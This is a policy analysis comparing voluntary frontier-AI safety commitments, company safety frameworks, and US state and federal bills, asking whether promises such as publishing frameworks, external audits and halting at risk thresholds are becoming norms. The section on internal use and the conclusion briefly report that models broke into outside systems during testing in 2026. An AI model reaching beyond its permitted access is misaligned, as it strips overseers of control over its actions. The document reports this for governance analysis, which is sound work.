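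Only the Seoul commitments and the EU code require risk thresholds, and only they have firm halt clauses. The two provisions belong together because a promise to stop is hard to apply without a defined stopping point. The other texts have at most a weaker version of one. China asks for baselines but imposes no duty to stop, while the G7 discourages risky releases but doesn't ask for thresholds.

Only the American accord requires board oversight and external audits. China's text is the only one with a separate promise to take precautions when releasing open-source models. Labelling of AI content also appears to be required only in the American accord, partly because this comparison covers only seven texts. The EU has a separate code on labelling, and a Chinese regulation has required labels since September 2025.

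The texts have not become steadily more demanding. Seoul covers 10 of the 11 clauses at least weakly, while the accord, more than two years later, covers three. However, the accord is extremely short, and it is firmer than any earlier text on who checks a company's work.

All six companies in the accord have also signed the Seoul pledge, although Nvidia did so only after the summit. The accord covers board oversight, the only heading in the table that the Seoul pledge omits, so these companies have promised something under every heading. The Seoul pledge requires thresholds but no outside check on them, while the accord provides for an auditor but has no thresholds. Auditors could check whether a company's controls kept risks below its Seoul thresholds, which would be a much better standard than whether the controls worked "as intended". Neither text obliges a company to ask its auditor to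 do this.

### METR's count of company policies

The most useful published comparison of this kind is METR's review of companies' own safety frameworks. METR read the 12 frameworks that were public in December 2025, recorded which of nine elements each contained, and published the passages it relied on. Six of the nine elements have a rough equivalent in the clause table.

| Element in METR's count | Company frameworks, out of 12 | Closest clause in the table | Texts that require or encourage it, out of 7 |
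|---|---:|---|---:|
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Testing before release | 6 |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Security of weights | 4 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Risk thresholds | 3 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Halt clause | 3 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Halt clause | 3 |
| Accountability | 12 | Board oversight | 2 |
| Accountability | 12 | External audit | 3 |

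Testing is common in both the company frameworks and the seven texts. Conditions for halting deployment are just as common in the frameworks, but fewer than half of the texts have a halt clause. Thresholds and the security of model weights also appear more often in the frameworks than in the texts. This is largely because all 12 companies signed the Seoul pledge, which asked for a framework built around thresholds. METR's high counts therefore show how widely signatories adopted the pledge's design, but they are weaker evidence that companies in general agree on it.

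The figures for accountability differ but don't conflict, because METR's category includes any intention to set up internal or external oversight. A company can therefore qualify without a board committee or an auditor.

The Seoul halt clause covers both development and deployment, but by METR's lists only six of the 12 frameworks have conditions for halting both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and Nvidia have them only for halting development, and Cohere has neither.

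METR's method records whether an element is present, but not how firm the commitment is. METR counts xAI as having thresholds, although the passage it quotes describes thresholds that the company "may utilize". Under the rule used for the seven texts, that wording would count as "encouraged" at best.

Company policies have also become less uniform. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and all three used capability thresholds. Six of the nine companies added since then use them.

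Some of the December 2025 count is out of date because it used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists five newer versions, up to 3.4. In the first of these, Anthropic dropped its seemingly unconditional promise to pause. Without Anthropic, the number of frameworks with conditions for halting both development and deployment falls to five.

Databases that sort policies by theme give a less precise picture. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight governance strategies in the White House text. AGORA also lists eight for the China AI Industry Alliance's 2024 commitments, although its editors have not yet validated the tags. The equal totals do not mean that the texts are equally strict, because a tag records only that a text covers a subject.

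### Which models and which harms

The same clause can apply to different models in different documents. Under the White House and Seoul commitments, coverage depends on how a model compares with others, while under the EU code it depends mainly on computing power. The G7 text refers to the most advanced systems without defining them, and the accord's four layers apply to "frontier models" without criteria for identifying them. China's testing clause is the broadest because it covers AI models in general, with extra tests for large ones. Under the New Delhi commitments, companies choose which of their systems to test.

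Differences in scope matter for specialised biology software, such as the AI models scientists use to design proteins and other biological material. Such a model could be dangerous even if it can't hold a conversation. It would probably fall outside the White House text, whose scope depends on a model's overall power, and outside the Seoul pledge and the EU code, which concern general-purpose models. China's promise to test models before release would cover it. Among company frameworks, G42's calls safeguards for biological design tools critical but notes that there is less research on how to assess them.

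The documents also differ in the harms they name. The White House, the G7, the EU code and the accord all name biological threats. The Seoul commitments refer to severe risks and leave each company to identify them, so one of the two texts with a firm halt clause doesn't specify which dangers should trigger a halt. China's text lists healthcare, education, industry, finance and law as areas for testing large models. A company could test its model's reliability in all five without asking it about weapons. The commitment on preventing misuse might require testing for this, but only if the company considers weapons a high-risk scenario.

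According to METR's list of the threats each company framework covers, 11 of the 12 include biological weapons or a wider category that contains them. Cohere's is the exception, and concentrates on problems such as malware, child sexual exploitation and unlawful discrimination. Six frameworks cover the use of AI to speed up AI research. Only two, from Google DeepMind and Nvidia, list manipulation, which every signatory of the EU's safety chapter must assess.

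### Developers, deployers and open weights

Most duties in these texts fall on the company that develops a model. A bank that uses a developer's model to answer customers' questions has almost no duties under any of the seven texts, even though it may be the first to see the model fail. The White House acknowledged different roles when it added software firms in September 2023. The G7 wrote separate principles for everyone involved in AI, but its code is for developers. This division makes sense for testing dangerous abilities, which a bank could rarely do, but less sense for incident reporting, because the developer may learn of a problem only if its customers report it.

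Open-weight models cause a more basic difficulty. METR notes that safeguards on deployment work only while the developer keeps the weights secure.

The texts treat open-weight models very differently. The White House commitments cover security only for unreleased weights, and the EU's security commitment ends when a company publishes them. The EU still expects signatories to assess the risk before publishing and to consider their release strategy when choosing safeguards. China's text calls for appropriate measures without giving examples. The accord requires companies to monitor models during deployment, which is impossible for copies on other people's computers. This affects at least two signatories, Meta and Nvidia, which have released open-weight models.

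### Models that nobody outside has used

The early documents focus on public release. The White House's red-teaming promise applied to major public releases, and China's applies before a company releases or updates a model, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for months without breaking either promise.

In 2026, models reached outside systems during testing, which showed why this is a problem. Anthropic alone has reported four such incidents, according to Mascellino.

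The Seoul commitments, the EU code and the accord also cover earlier stages. Seoul's halt clause covers development, the EU code requires signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, and the accord applies its controls during training. None of the three clearly requires a separate decision before a company's own staff start to use a new model widely. California's SB 53 comes closer, since it requires large developers to describe how they review risks before deciding to use a model extensively in-house. The version of Google DeepMind's framework that METR examined required an internal review before large-scale in-house use of models that had crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

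### A dangerous result a week before launch

Suppose a company plans to launch a frontier model worldwide in a week, without publishing its weights. Its testers then find that the model gives people with basic scientific training real help in making a known biological weapon. The table shows what each text would mean for a company that had adopted it.

| Text | What must the company do? | Whom must it tell? | May it still release the model? |
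|---|---|---|---|
| White House 2023 | Complete its red-teaming and report on safety tests | The public, in its report on the model | Yes |
| Hiroshima | Nothing strictly; it should reduce the risk | Nobody strictly; it should inform the public and share information about risks | It should not if it considers the risk substantial |
| Seoul | Compare the result with its own threshold and add safeguards if the model has reached it | The public, in general terms; trusted bodies should receive details it withholds | Only if it judges the remaining risk to be below the threshold |
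| China 2025 | Prevent misuse, if it considers this a high-risk scenario | The public, through model documents or service agreements | Yes |
| EU code | Reassess the risk, add safeguards and normally use outside evaluators | The AI Office | Only if it judges the risk acceptable |
| New Delhi | Nothing | Nobody | Yes |
| Accord 2026 | Make sure its controls work and fix any problems | The committee of its board | Yes |

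The White House text may look surprisingly lax. It requires the company to search for this danger and publish a report on its safety tests, but it does not make release depend on the results. The company would also have to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous abilities with governments, with no deadline. Bad publicity might still persuade the company to delay release.

Under the Seoul commitments, how a company must respond to a test result depends on the thresholds it set in its framework beforehand. The passages METR collected show how much these thresholds differ. Microsoft rates a model as medium risk if it gives some help to an expert with a doctorate who is developing a known weapon. It rates the model as high risk if it gives meaningful help to someone with a general scientific education, and must then bring the risk back down to medium. Meta's threshold depends on how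 far a model would "uniquely" enable an attack, so a model could stay below it if similar help were available from another source. The two companies could therefore get the same test result and reach different decisions, both consistent with the Seoul pledge.

The EU code would probably delay the launch the most. A week would rarely be enough for outside testing if the company had not yet arranged it. The company could launch sooner if it qualified for an exemption, but it would still have to judge the risk acceptable. It would not have to file a serious incident report, because a worrying test result has not harmed anyone. The AI Office would learn of the result from the model report, which is due by the time the company puts the model on the market.

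The accord names biosecurity as an area to monitor, so the company would have to detect a problem like this. According to the Free Press Journal, the companies also declared that they should resolve issues promptly. The accord does not specify whether a dangerous ability is itself an issue, or whether the company must resolve it before release. A cautious board could still postpone the launch using its ordinary power over the company.

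The accord also does not require the company to tell the government. Duball reports that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI. Those agencies could prepare better if they knew what a model could do before criminals had access to it.

The separate government review of June 2026 wouldn't fill this gap, because it is voluntary and selects models only for their hacking ability.

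Most large developers have adopted several of these texts, and the strictest one matters most. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the White House commitments, the Seoul pledge, the EU code, the New Delhi commitments and the accord. The EU code and the Seoul pledge bar them from releasing a model until they judge the risk low enough, and the AI Office can challenge that judgement under the EU AI Act. Meta signed all of these except the EU code, so the Seoul pledge contains the only firm halt clause it has accepted among the seven texts, and Meta itself decides whether that clause applies. Meta must still comply with the Act in Europe.

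DeepSeek signed only the original version of China's commitments, which would allow the release. Its own December 2026 policy is stricter and would forbid the release if the company judged the risk unacceptable.

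## Whether the shared promises are becoming international norms

A promise becomes an international norm when companies or governments in different countries expect one another, including those that never signed anything, to keep it. Its appearance in several texts isn't enough to show this, because drafters may have copied it from each other.

### A test for a norm

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink gave the best-known account of how international norms develop in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a particular identity, such as states. A norm emerges when campaigners persuade some governments to adopt it. If enough do, it spreads rapidly, because the rest don't want to be seen as exceptions. Eventually people take it for granted and hardly discuss it, as with women's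 right to vote in most countries.

Finnemore and Sikkink thought that norms rarely spread rapidly until about a third of the world's states had adopted them. For example, about 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

The threshold of a third of all states is a poor measure for promises that only a few dozen companies can make. The other condition is more useful here. A norm also needs the support of the states without which it can't achieve its purpose. For frontier AI, these are the United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers are based.

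Four signs help to establish how far a promise has come:

- **Repeated wording.** Similar promises appear in texts by different authors.
- **Practice.** Companies do what the promise describes, ideally including some that never made it.
- **Criticism.** Others object when a company breaks the promise, and the company feels it has to answer. An excuse counts in the norm's favour. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 1986, when it held that a state which defends a breach by claiming an exception confirms the rule.
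- **Law.** Legislatures make the promise compulsory.

The last sign makes the second harder to interpret, because once a law requires companies to publish something, publishing it is no longer evidence that they would have done so anyway.

The results differ sharply for three of the main promises:

| Promise | Wording | Practice | Criticism | Law | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Firm in the Seoul pledge; a summary, in some cases, in the EU code | 12 of 20 Seoul signatories by December 2025 | Regular public grading | California, New York, Illinois | Spreading, mostly among American companies |
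| External audit | Firm only in the 2026 accord | First deadline is 31 December 2026 | Mostly calls for compulsory audits | Illinois; optional in California and New York | Emerging |
| Halt at a threshold | Firm in the Seoul pledge and the EU code | A few delays, but several weakened promises | Strong, and companies reply | No American state | Emerging and disputed |

### What legislatures have adopted

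California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The law requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company still writes its own framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

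The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. The EU can fine a company 3 percent of its turnover or more.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The final version uses the same size criteria as California's law. Companies have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

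South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and set up a system for managing safety incidents. They send the results to the science ministry but don't have to publish a framework. The largest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

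The broadest comparison of such rules is CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study by a Washington think tank. It covers nine texts: six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law. Four measures recur in all of them:

1. a safety framework, which the company writes and keeps up to date;
2. transparency, meaning that the company publishes the framework, often with parts removed;
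3. risk assessment, to identify a model's dangerous capabilities;
4. risk mitigation, to prevent or reduce catastrophic harm.

CSIS's sample is too narrow to support its description of these as an emerging "global" baseline. Seven of the nine texts are American, and the study doesn't compare laws from South Korea, Japan or China. Three of the six state bills were not law when CSIS ended its analysis in June 2026. Newsom had vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and Michigan and Massachusetts had not passed theirs. The Korean law would also match only part of the list, since it includes risk assessment and mitigation but not publication.

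The nine texts are also not independent. According to CSIS, they developed together because many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups worked on them. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, one of the researchers who scored the White House signatories, was a vice chair for the code's transparency chapter and co-wrote the policy report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. Finnemore and Sikkink would expect this overlap, since a small group of committed people usually starts a norm. But it makes the texts' agreement weaker evidence of an international norm than it would be if unconnected people had worked on them.

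The texts also differ on which risks the four measures cover. The newer state laws focus on disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The EU code adds large-scale manipulation and requires companies to consider fundamental rights. EU regulators, but not California's, might therefore require a company to analyse whether its model could manipulate voters.

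### Publishing a safety framework

This promise is the strongest candidate for a norm. Legislators in three states have made it compulsory, and companies that fall short seem to feel some pressure to offer a substitute. IBM and Samsung, for instance, published documents of a different kind after signing at Seoul, which they would have had little reason to do if nobody had expected anything from them.

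The strongest recent evidence comes from DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul pledge. Its December 2026 policy links test results to the release of model weights, which the Chinese commitments it signed in 2024 didn't require. American and European law may have had little to do with the decision, but Chinese law might have influenced it. Writing in DigiChina's *Forum* about China's World AI Conference of July 2026, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies could release. DeepSeek may have wanted its own policy in place before the government imposed one.

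The norm is spreading among American developers but is still at an early stage in China, where one company is not enough to establish it. Three other Chinese companies signed the Seoul pledge, Zhipu at the summit and MiniMax and 01.AI later, but none had published a framework by December 2025. They seem to have faced little criticism at home for not doing so.

### External audit

American legislators have repeatedly added independent checks to bills and then removed them. CSIS traces what happened in each state:

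- **California:** legislators added compulsory third-party evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and took it out of the final text. Companies need only disclose whether they used outsiders.
- **New York:** the first version of RAISE required it, but the provision met fierce opposition and the signed law has the same disclosure rule as California's.
- **Illinois:** SB 315, which the state approved in 2026, makes it compulsory.
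- **Michigan:** a pending bill would do the same.

CSIS discusses testing a model and auditing a company together, although they are different tasks. The Illinois law seems to include a real audit, because outside reviewers must report where a developer has failed to comply and can face penalties. CSIS worries that these penalties could discourage independent researchers from doing such work. The risk is greatest for small groups, which may be unable to afford a legal dispute with a company they have criticised.

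There is also disagreement about whether anyone can yet audit AI companies properly. In a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that third-party audits and several other proposed duties relied on methods "that do not yet exist". This is a good reason not to treat an early audit as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to delay audits, because auditors can already check simple matters, such as whether a company ran the tests in its own framework before a release.

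Critics have mostly complained that audits are optional. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that auditing had to be "both mandatory and conducted independently". Two weeks later, six companies promised in the White House accord to hire auditors. If this promise has become a norm, the other five companies or the White House would object publicly if one company missed the deadline of 31 December. Silence would suggest that the promise mattered little after the signing.

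### Halting at a threshold

Companies sometimes hold back a dangerous model, but most don't want to be obliged to. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a limited group of vetted organisations access to its Mythos model, instead of releasing it to the public, because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. CSIS considers this consistent with the Seoul halt clause, although a restricted release still puts a model into use. But two months before the decision, Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause, so the episode is better evidence of the company's judgement than of the promise's effect.

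CSIS argues that no authority could have compelled Anthropic's decision, and that another company might have released the model for commercial reasons. On 12 June, however, the US government used export controls to block foreigners' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The government therefore had some power over who could use a model, but export controls were a blunt tool and did not restrict Americans' access.

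Legislators have been unwilling to turn the halt clause into law. SB 1047 would have prohibited companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to *SB53 APCP analysis* (2025), a legislative analysis of the bill that followed it. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act included a similar ban, but the final text did not. CSIS attributes such changes to industry opposition and concern that the rules were too burdensome.

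The response to broken or weakened promises is more encouraging. When four leading developers weakened their halt clauses, reviewers marked them down and Anthropic published a long defence. But Anthropic argued that a company shouldn't make such a promise alone, which challenges the norm itself rather than claiming an exception to it. Its later support for a joint pause suggests that companies might accept halting as a shared duty before they accept it as an individual one.

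### The federal bills of December 2026

Most of the voluntary texts let the company decide whether to halt, while the main bills in Congress would give that decision to the government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

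| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard, but the government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators working inside companies | Government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary could block release |

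The SAFE AI Act would make the most promises binding. Its sponsors' outline, described in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), includes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. Evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally, a step the voluntary texts mostly do not cover. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

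The draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. The voluntary texts have no real equivalent. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. They think the draft's biggest problem is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The power to issue emergency orders, however, would begin almost immediately.

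An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would have placed more duties on larger companies. According to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*, any developer that trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have had to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have needed a published safety framework and an annual independent audit. The largest companies would have faced continuing assessments by licensed verification organisations, according to BillTrack50.

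The July version would also have overridden state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a draft senators were negotiating in September also included an override of state AI laws, along with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block models. None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws. This matters especially for external audits, because a weak federal law could have cancelled the Illinois requirement before anyone had seen whether it worked.

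Narrower bills deal with single powers. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a July proposal that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A month earlier, CSIS had found that the kill switch had lost support in the states. Developers need this ability to keep a promise to shut a model down at a threshold, though having it doesn't commit them to doing so.

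All these proposals are a long way from becoming law. Bills that the current Congress doesn't pass lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to start again. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three December proposals with a Republican sponsor, and President Trump has so far preferred voluntary agreements. Companies may also resist the details. In October, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

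### What states have told one another

Finnemore and Sikkink wrote about norms among states, and governments have agreed on much less than companies have. The United States and China endorsed the same declaration at only two of four AI summits.

| Declaration | United States | China | On severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
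| Seoul, May 2024 | Yes | No | Developers of frontier AI have a particular responsibility |
| Paris, February 2025 | No | Yes | A general call for safe and trustworthy AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | No mention |

In the Bletchley Declaration, twenty-eight countries and the EU recognised that AI poses severe risks and promised to keep discussing them, but they set no rules for companies. The declaration is still the strongest agreement on those risks between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

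The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris summit statement, but for nearly opposite reasons, so their refusals are poor evidence of a common position. US Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security.

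The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, but the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, called for firmly rejecting global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In September 2026, however, while it held the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, the United States published a voluntary pledge to train workers for jobs that use AI. The pledge, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), has a blank space for the signatory's name and makes no promise about safety.

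The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new AI dialogue. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the US did not at first issue a matching statement, and that the Lima understanding was still the only concrete one between the two governments.

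Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, and China said in its account that AI should always be under human control. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reported a more specific claim by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put that in a written statement after the talks.

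"Human control" can mean different things. At Lima it meant that a person decides whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explains in the DigiChina collection that "controllability" in Chinese policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In his July 2026 speech, Xi made his first known reference to loss of control as a risk of AI in particular, which brings the two vocabularies closer. But Arcesati thought it was still unclear whether China's leaders shared the worry that a model might pursue aims its developers never intended.

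Asia Society argues that in both the United States and China, different bodies hold the expertise to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results. CAISI can test a model but can't stop its release, and China has not clearly empowered any body to evaluate frontier risks. Even if the two presidents agreed on a threshold, neither would have an agency ready to apply it.

**Proposals for a wider agreement.** On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks match two of the promises tested here, so the compact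 could extend them beyond the companies that have already made them. Britain would have more influence if it had adopted those promises itself. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

Singapore has proposed a UN convention, which, unlike the summit declarations, would legally bind the states that ratified it. It would need American support to reach most of the leading developers, and the position Kratsios took in New Delhi makes that support unlikely for now.

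China has gone furthest in building an institution. In July 2026, 29 countries from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Schaefer describes it as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring developing countries to Chinese AI technology. She would want to see a broader range of countries join before concluding that it was gaining influence. We can't tell from its founding what, if anything, it will ask of AI developers.

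### Convergence, rival blocs or cheap agreement

Companies and governments may be gradually converging. The four measures in the CSIS study support this, as do the borrowed wording in China's commitments and DeepSeek's new policy. Weapons may be the most promising subject for further convergence. Asia Society points out that both governments list chemical, biological and nuclear misuse among the dangers of AI, and that neither wants such knowledge to reach third parties. But so far the convergence has mostly been in documents rather than in decisions about release.

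Another interpretation, that the world is splitting into rival blocs around an American technology package and a Shanghai organisation, describes the competition for customers and diplomatic influence well but explains the content of the promises less well. The sharpest differences don't follow that divide. The EU's rules are much stricter than Washington's, Illinois requires an audit that California doesn't, and Chinese firms signed promises that came partly from an American list. The blocs could still do harm by making it difficult to verify anything across the divide, even where both sides have promised the same thing.

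The least flattering interpretation is that everyone agrees only on what is easy to do, as Downs and colleagues suspected of many treaties. If so, publishing a document should spread fastest, audits more slowly and halting most slowly, which is what has happened. This interpretation also explains why SB 53 and RAISE lost their most demanding provisions before becoming law. CSIS describes the most widely accepted measures as a minimum common denominator.

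This last interpretation fits the evidence best up to the middle of 2026. Since then, some actors have accepted greater sacrifices. OpenAI delayed valuable training in August, six companies promised external audits in September, and members of Congress proposed giving the government power to block models in December. All three followed incidents in which models broke into outside systems, so doing nothing had also become riskier. An accident may make people willing to accept a promise that seemed too burdensome in 2024, and norms on halting may depend more on the next serious incident than on the next summit.
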